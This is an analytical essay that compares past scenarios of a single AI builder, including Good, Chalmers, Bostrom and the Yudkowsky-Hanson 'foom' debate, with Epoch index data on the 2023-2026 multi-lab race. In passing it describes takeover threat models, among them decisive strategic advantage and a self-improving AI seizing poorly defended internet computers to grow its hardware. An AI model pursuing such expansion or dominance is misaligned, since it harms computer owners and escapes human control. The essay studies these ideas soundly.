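# Who would build advanced AI: what earlier scenarios expected and the multi-lab race that followed

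## What is being compared, and how a scenario is scored

People have speculated since the 1950s about who would build the first machine able to outthink its makers, and many pictured a single builder, whether a leading laboratory, a secret government project, or a small team with a breakthrough. In physicist Max Tegmark's story *The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), hand-picked researchers inside one company start up their machine while their families believe they are on a corporate retreat. In 2026, several companies sell rival models of similar ability, and Chinese developers and publishers of freely downloadable models are some months behind.

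Comparing the earlier scenarios with the multi-lab race that followed takes some care, because not all of them were meant as predictions and part of what they described concerns a stage of AI development that may still lie ahead.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at a given date. The frontrunner is the developer with the most capable system at that date. Lead time is the number of weeks or months a follower takes to reach a level the frontrunner has already reached. It is easy to confuse with tenure, which is how long one model stays at the top of a ranking. Suppose a laboratory releases the best model in January and replaces it with a better one of its own in February, and no rival matches the January model until June. The January model's tenure was one month, but the laboratory's lead time was five months.

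A fast follower is a developer that reaches a level of capability soon after the frontrunner does, often at lower cost. One cheap way to do this is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and modify it.

The remaining terms come from an older literature about what happens once machines match people. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world, and global if the whole economy of AI developers and users grows together. A fast takeoff can be global, with no single owner. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software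 copies of human brains do the world's skilled work and the entire global economy doubles in months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" in his book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*. His earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic and even a moral code that everybody ends up following. Either a treaty or a laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage could therefore create a singleton.

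An outcome is unipolar if one actor dominates, and multipolar if several actors have comparable power. Grace cautions that AI as a whole could become far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies.

### Good's argument, and the step it lacks

The idea that the first such machine matters more than any later one usually goes back, in this literature, to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. There were precursors. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates Good's own first version to 1959. But the statement that everyone repeats is a single paragraph by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning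 the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
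5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

(Chalmers and Yudkowsky both leave off the proviso when they quote the passage. Tegmark keeps it.)

The move from step 3 to step 4 needs more argument than Good supplied. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), supplies it. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, then it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. The improvements continue endlessly, but their total may be small. If the first redesign brought a gain of 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 and so on, intelligence would level off at a little over a fifth above the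 starting point. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to produce a comparable gain in the intelligence of the next design.

Chalmers also restated the argument as three premises. There will be AI of human level before long; soon after that there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. None of the premises specifies the number of developers, so the conclusion would hold whether one laboratory or forty built the superintelligence.

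Yudkowsky compared the speed of AI improvement to that of a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron's fissions release. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies out if it is below. In the first man-made pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because some of the neutrons arrived with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, which are released immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The analogue for AI is the return on reinvested intelligence, or how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky asked whether "an AI" or a whole global population of AIs might cross the threshold, so even explosive growth is compatible with many owners. His concrete scenario, though, follows a single machine, "the first machine intelligence system"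 to achieve lasting returns.

For one project to end up alone in front, a further assumption is needed, that improvements stay inside the project that makes them. Yudkowsky discusses this under the heading of local versus distributed explosions. He argues that even if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the richest country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the runner-up, because knowledge spreads across borders. China was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3, and Yudkowsky attributed the difference to China easily importing what others had already worked out. His contrary case is human evolution, in which the ancestors of humans drew steadily away from chimpanzees because no useful mutation in one line could enter the gene pool of the other.

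A toy calculation shows that accelerating progress widens a laboratory's lead only if the laboratory can keep its designs to itself. Chalmers reports an argument, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed every two years of designers' working time, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series would finish after four years, though physical limits would intervene before then. Suppose a second laboratory follows the same path six months behind. When the leader reaches the end of the series, the follower has been going for three and a half years and has made three doublings. Its computers are eight times as fast as when it started, but it is hopelessly behind. If the follower can copy each of the leader's designs within days, however, the six-month lead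 almost vanishes. Bostrom's later argument about how long a lead must be depends on the same two quantities, the pace of takeoff and the rate of leakage.

Good did not assume that one builder would win. Three years before his famous paper, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he considered what would happen if America and Russia built the first two machines. He thought the two machines need not come into conflict, but would meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He also thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations. In his account, the single machine comes about through merger and policy.

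### Four kinds of text

Good made forecasts as well as arguments. The forecasts were wrong, but that doesn't change how strong the five steps above are. In the 1962 essay he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the 1965 paper, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

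A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably by a stated date, so events can count directly against it. Vague forecasts are harder to test. Bostrom's opinion that Earth-originating life will more likely than not eventually form a singleton is a forecast, but it sets no date, so nothing we could observe in 2026 would count against it.

An author who makes a conditional argument claims only that one thing follows from another, for example that one project will win if takeoff is fast. Only a fast takeoff with several winners would refute that claim. The existence of many laboratories before any takeoff does not refute it, but can be evidence about whether the condition will be met. An author who also predicted that a fast takeoff was likely, and soon, can be judged on that forecast as well.

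Stories are harder to score fairly. Yudkowsky warns that "detailed storytelling" brings in many auxiliary assumptions, and he keeps the argument for each of his cases separate from the scenario that illustrates it. Incidental details, such as the Friday morning and the energy drinks in Tegmark's story, should not count against a scenario. It should be scored on who builds the machine, whether anyone else is close, and what the builders do with it. If a story gets these wrong, it was a poor guide for planning, which is a milder criticism than calling it a bad prediction.

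Decisions also show what people expected, and they are better evidence of belief than essays because they commit money and careers. OpenAI's founders, for example, set up a new laboratory in 2015 partly because they feared that an existing one would reach advanced AI alone. But a decision can change the outcome its makers expected. Starting a second laboratory makes a monopoly less likely, so a crowded field later on is weak evidence that the fear was mistaken. A decision should therefore be judged on both the expectation behind it and its effect on the field.

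### Five questions and three verdicts

The same five questions go to every case, whatever kind of text it is:

1. How many developers are at or near the frontier?
2. What kind of developer are they: companies, states or small teams? Grace notes that Bostrom separates the people who work on a project from the people who control it, so a company under government direction counts under both heads.
3. How far ahead is the frontrunner, in lead time rather than tenure?
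4. Does the developer hide the system or sell it? Grace doubts that this will be much of a strategic choice, since one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances. A lone inventor of writing, she points out, should not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power.
5. Who follows, and by what route: independent work, copying, theft, or published weights?

Many texts answer only two or three of these, and silence earns no verdict.

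An answer is borne out if it matches the field up to October 2026, and contradicted if its author committed to a claim that does not match. It is not yet testable if it depends on a condition that has not clearly occurred, most often a takeoff. Each answer is scored separately because one author can be right about the number of developers and wrong about their kind, which an overall score would hide.

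Almost any failed prediction could be called "not yet testable" by saying that it applies only after a takeoff, so the label covers only what the author made conditional on one. A prediction that a small team would win after takeoff is not yet testable, but a prediction that small teams working unobserved would lead in the years *before* takeoff can be scored now. Takeoff may also come gradually, as AI systems take over more of the research that makes the next AI systems better (recursive self-improvement), in which case there will be no clear date when the remaining predictions become testable. For Question 4, a claim that some hidden system exists is much harder to contradict than a claim that nobody will sell one, because public releases reveal what developers sell and very little about what they keep back.

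Good's 1962 essay is a convenient test of this method. Its date of 1978 is a forecast, and events contradicted it. Its scene with two machines has two builders in two rival countries, which answers the first two questions, and gives neither a significant lead. But the scene is conditional, and its condition has not been met. In 2026 the closest foreign rivals of the American companies are Chinese rather than Russian, and no machines can yet hold a summit and settle their own affairs, as Good imagined. The merger therefore can't be tested yet. The single oracle under the United Nations was a recommendation, so it isn't scored.

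## The field as it developed from 2023 to 2026

Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model. All three companies keep the trained parameters of their best models secret and sell access to the models. The public mostly uses chat applications such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, while businesses pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models. Two months later, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 and included it in every paid subscription. Hindustan Times covered the launch in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models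 deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their strongest cybersecurity models for vetted customers. Anthropic's is Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's is GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

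Two more American companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, trail the leaders by a gap that has varied considerably. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, but it offers Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. xAI sells access to its Grok models.

Most of the Chinese developers release model weights for free. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) do so for their leading models. Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models but only sells access to others, such as Qwen3-Max. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, also publishes open-weight models but has no ECI score. Mistral, in France, releases the weights of some models and only sells access to others.

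### How the index works

Models from different years are hard to compare on a single benchmark. The models of 2026 get nearly full marks on many benchmarks that separated the models of 2023, and a benchmark hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would have given every 2023 model a score near zero. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by using models that have taken several of them. If the same models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, then B is harder, and Epoch can compare a model that has taken only B with one that has taken only A.

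The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, or ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 percent and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72 percent. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 39 and 59 percent. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar capability, but over a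 narrower range.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using only benchmark scores, not release dates, company names or computing budgets. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to receive an ECI.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that rate, a model with a 2-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer.

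The two anchor models' scores are exact by definition, and every other score is an estimate with a range. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and members of its safety team worked on it with Epoch. This is a possible conflict of interest because Epoch ranks Google's models, although Epoch owns the index and runs it independently. The paper reports that the scores agree with experts' opinions of the models. Google has also led the index for less time than either of the other two companies that have topped it.

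### Seventeen changes of leader

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it remained the leading model for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader from then until mid-2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. The longest tenure after GPT-4's was that of OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

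Those figures are for individual models, and the lead changed less often between companies than between models. The dates and scores below are Epoch's, as of 1 September 2026, and the grouping by company and the day counts are derived from them.

| Company | Leading models | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
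| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
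| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 (still leading on 1 September) |

In eight of the 17 changes in the lead, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The other nine moved the lead from one company to another. Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led on 668 of 831 days (80 percent), Anthropic on 124 and Google on 39. Rivals repeatedly overtook OpenAI for a few weeks at a time, but each of its last three spells in the lead lasted six or seven months.

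Most of these changes were small. The median gain over the previous leader was 2 points, while the intervals around the leaders' scores are mostly between 3 and 7 points wide. Only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous leader by more than the uncertainty. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 took it from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8.

Epoch recalculates every score as new results arrive, so with margins this small the order can change even when no lab has released a new model. In an edition that Epoch used to compare American and Chinese models, with its newest entries from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, which would have kept Google in the lead that month. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 Pro is 2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's lead ends after 23 days. In an edition that Epoch used in spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro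 scores higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which would give Google another two weeks in the lead that February and March.

Even the count of three companies is somewhat uncertain. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the top score at the time. It scores slightly higher than o3 in both older editions and slightly lower in the newest one.

### From points to months

A gap between two scores is easier to interpret as a lead time, which is the gap divided by the current rate of improvement. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. At the current rate, a 2-point gap is a lead of about seven and a half weeks. At Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15 points a year, it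 is about seven weeks.

Two ways of measuring the lag behind the top score give the same result for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, which was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that gap is 4.4 months. The top score first passed 157.3 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release. The two methods won't always agree so closely, because the top score moves in jumps while the trend is smooth.

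The conversion shows how long ago the frontrunner reached the follower's current level. Reading it as the time the follower needs to reach the frontrunner's current level assumes that the follower will improve as fast as the frontrunner did.

The next table applies the conversion to each developer's best model as of 1 September 2026. The gaps and months are again calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
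|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
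| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17.1 |

This snapshot falls between releases for some companies. Google's entry comes from its cheaper Flash line because its last top-of-the-range model in the data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dates from February. Kimi K3 scores 0.2 points higher than any Google model in the table, a difference too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty.

The labs behind the leader also changed places. Meta was almost at the frontier in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 1 point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine months later, its Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points below the top model. xAI was 6 points behind with Grok-2 in December 2024, less than 1 point behind with Grok 4 in July 2025, and 6 points behind again by August 2026.

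For the leading companies, one can skip the conversion and look up how long a rival took to match each top score. GPT-5 held the top score for 61 days before OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 Pro, but no other company reached GPT-5's score for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro after only 23 days, and Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. These times can depend heavily on what counts as a match. No rival scored higher than o3 until seven months after its release, but Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks.

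### Chinese and open-weight followers

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 was developed in the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures run to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and measured how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within 1 point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

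Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day and then drops when a strong Chinese model comes out. The day before Kimi K3 was released, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was about seven months behind. The release cut the gap to a little over four months. Applying Epoch's rule to its September 2026 scores gives a lag of between four and eight months throughout 2026 up to that date, which is no clear improvement on the earlier average. But because the frontier was moving at 14 points a year, Chinese labs had to progress rapidly just to keep the gap constant.

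Comparing open-weight with closed models overlaps with comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. American companies publish some weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025 and scored 9 points lower.

Epoch AI calculates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the frontier. By the conversion above, 8 points should be nearly seven months. The measured lag is shorter because Epoch used a lenient definition of catching up. It recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those runs. Requiring the open model's main estimate to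 be higher raises the average lag to six months. Epoch had earlier put the lag at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight developers have not been narrowing the gap.

The true gap may be even wider. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions nobody can prepare for, possibly because the models' developers try harder to raise public benchmark scores. This matters most for Chinese developers, whose apparent half-year lag was measured largely on public tests.

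### What public scores leave out

The ECI covers only models that outsiders can test, not those that laboratories or governments keep private. The lead times here are therefore between public models, and the gap between the laboratories' internal models could be larger or smaller. The data do show that no government or small unknown team has publicly released the best model. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute is the closest to a state developer in Epoch's table. Its Falcon-180B, from September 2023, scored 14 points lower than GPT-4.

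A single score also doesn't show what each company is good at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra took the lead in the ECI in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's score of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone was a record, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, though Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task.

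A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Late in 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. If the scenarios are about machines that can take over AI research, a lead on benchmarks is only indirect evidence of being closer to building them.

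By November 2026 Google was back among the leaders. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, PYMNTS reported. Gemini 4 Carbon was still better at automating business workflows, scoring 53.9 percent to Fable's 51.4 in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI then took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, but called it bad at software engineering.

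At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, usually separated by weeks or a few months. xAI, Meta and the stronger Chinese developers are mostly four to eight months behind, and Mistral and others are further back. No company has a monopoly, because rivals have matched every public lead so far. But not every developer can compete at the frontier. Stability AI, Databricks, Salesforce, Baichuan and 01.AI all had models in Epoch's table in 2023, and none has a 2026 model there. Newcomers can still join the followers, as the American start-up Thinking Machines did in July 2026 with a model at the level GPT-5 had reached 11 months earlier. Since GPT-4's release, xAI is the only company outside the leading three to have come within a point of the top score. It did so with Grok 4, which GPT-5 beat by 3 points four weeks later.

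## The small team: the Yudkowsky-Hanson debate, 2008 to 2013

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. They debated the question again in person in 2011. In 2013, Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a local, fast takeoff that lasts weeks or hours.

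The blogger Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a reader, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventors building on each other's work. But Hanson also thought that an economy full of machine minds would grow far faster than today's, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether that growth would be confined to one place.

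*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, compares how well the two men's predictions in the book had held up. It judges each prediction by how much the following 15 years would have surprised someone who believed it. The reviewer also recalls that Yudkowsky had a practical interest in small teams, since in 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking on its website for money to build its own self-improving AI.

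### An imaginary company and a real one

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions on improving them, selling a few minor patents along the way but keeping the important improvements for its own toolmakers. Eventually its costs will be so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

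The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of better tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

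Yudkowsky attributed the failure to a weak feedback loop. He thought success depended on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design, and Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains.

Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms leads the others. The gap widens if firms have unequal resources, if earlier wins help a firm to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if firms buy from each other, follow the same standards or leak information. The best firm also leads the second best by less when there are more competitors. Hanson noted that our own form of life seems to have wiped out every other on Earth, while farming and industry produced much smaller gaps, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more. They therefore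 largely agreed on what would decide the number of winners, but disagreed about what AI would be like.

### Yudkowsky's case for one winner

Human brains have stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years, and in that time human knowledge has grown more or less exponentially. An AI that rewrites itself would be different, because its work improves the thing that does the work. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond. Without reinvestment, total returns grow in a straight line:

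$$y = m t$$

With reinvestment, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, and the result is compound interest:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m y, \qquad y = e^{m t}$$

Yudkowsky reasoned that if feedback turns linear growth into exponential growth, it should turn exponential growth into something faster still. But self-improvement could also stall. A program that optimises other programs might optimise itself once, become 50 percent faster and never improve again. He thought a smooth takeoff between these extremes unlikely, because it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

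That argument implies a fast takeoff, but not a small or single winner. Yudkowsky thought a small team could win because AI depended on insight. He estimated that about ten insights were missing, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. He also thought that hardware mattered little. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2008. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power required, and that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person. He reasoned that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran through two billion cycles, and he didn't think evolution had designed the brain very cleverly. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, millions of desktop computers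 were already powerful enough, and a rich company had little advantage over a clever group with no money.

More hardware could still help an AI that was already improving itself. Such an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent others. Yudkowsky imagined it expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of human ancestors had taken about five million years to grow fivefold.

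Yudkowsky's case for a single winner depended on improvements staying inside the AI that made them. He argued that if two AIs each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts about it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, even if the same programmers had built both on the same design. Different designs would make sharing even harder, and the designs he saw at AI conferences were so varied that he found it hard to imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned. He thought improvements to code would be just as hard to share, since an AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code.

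AIs might overcome this barrier if they understood each other's algorithms. But Yudkowsky argued that AIs capable of this could also do AI research, so a takeoff would already have started by the time they could trade improvements. He also considered a community of AIs that share everything and take off together. He thought it would leave people behind, like a country in which nobody can invest. His warning about what happens to humanity applies equally if there are many developers.

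### Hanson's alternative

Hanson thought that AI designs varied so much in 2008 because the field was young. He argued that almost every technology starts out in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later looks obvious. People once tried steam-powered cars, for example, and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He also argued that visionaries pursue incompatible designs, while commercial software developers try much harder to follow common standards, which make sharing easier.

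Hanson also doubted that a few insights would be enough. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects passages in which he suggested that the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law, with a few large ones and very many small ones, and that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He put great weight on "content", the knowledge and skill that a society accumulates. If someone improved the brains of a few people and left them in a forest, he said, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

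Yudkowsky summarised the future he took Hanson to expect, while warning that he might be attacking a straw man. In that future, a large population of AIs would trade knowledge and skills, each as good as a person or better in its own field but none good at everything. Together with their owners and suppliers, they would grow exponentially, as the economy does now, but with a much shorter doubling time. Yudkowsky objected that human abilities depend on shared mental machinery, so an AI that could do biological research as a person does would need a whole mind, and that mind could learn other jobs too. He compared such specialised AIs to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not light bulbs.

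Their dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already proved useful on familiar cases, such as those of economics. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to find good concepts.

### The premises after 15 years

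Readers have disagreed most about sharing learned content, among the premises that bear on the number of developers. The LessWrong reviewer called Hanson "the clear winner". AI developers have settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. They routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, for example by extending a language model to handle images. They can even average the parameters of two variants of the same original network and get a working blend.

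Some commenters objected. One would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly discard old systems and train new ones from scratch. Others noted that if one language model has learned fact X and another has learned fact Y, there is no easy way to merge them into a model that knows both. Averaging their parameters works only if the models had a common starting point and similar early training.

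But distillation, which needs only a model's outputs, affects the number of developers more than merging does. By 2023 hobbyists were using it to transfer abilities from GPT-4 to variants of Meta's Llama. Yudkowsky had allowed that AIs might exchange knowledge through a specially designed language, but ordinary text has worked well enough. He was right that one network's internal concepts are hard to move directly into another, but wrong to conclude that what a project's AI had learned would stay with that project.

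The reviewer found Yudkowsky "pretty clearly wrong" about the sharing of algorithms, because a better transformer would help with speech recognition, language and images, whoever had invented it. One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, who was writing about AIs that change their own code and try to trade the changes. The improvements that have spread so far have mostly come from human researchers, so his prediction about trade between AIs can't be judged yet. However, he made his conclusion conditional on AI projects continuing to have "completely incommensurable architectures". They no longer do, so a laboratory that wants to keep an improvement to itself now has to keep it secret.

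The third premise, that insight matters more than computing power, proved the least accurate. The reviewer dates the rise of modern AI to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its creators trained it in about a week on graphics processors (GPUs), which let them use a much bigger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled roughly every six months. The reviewer argues that this increase was nearly always essential to better performance, which contradicts the belief that a desktop was enough.

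Commenters offered several defences. One imagined sending either modern GPUs or modern research papers back to 2008, and expected the papers to get people pretty far on the hardware of the day. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a language model once someone has trained it, so thinking may take little computing power even if finding the right parameters takes a lot. The reviewer replied that models small enough to run on a laptop were much weaker than GPT-4, and that running a fixed, less-than-human mind on a 2023 computer hardly confirms a claim about running a human-level mind on a 2008 one.

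Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of computing power to the limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact of computer science. That may be true, since nobody has shown that a desktop from 2008 couldn't run a human-level mind. But researchers' limitations also determine who can build AI. If people can find good systems only by spending enormous amounts on computing, a small team without money will not be first, even if an ideal programmer could have managed with less.

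Expensive computing doesn't by itself lead to many competitors. Hanson himself listed unequal resources among the factors that widen the gap between competitors, so one very rich company might have pulled far ahead. That didn't happen, because several companies could raise enough money to compete.

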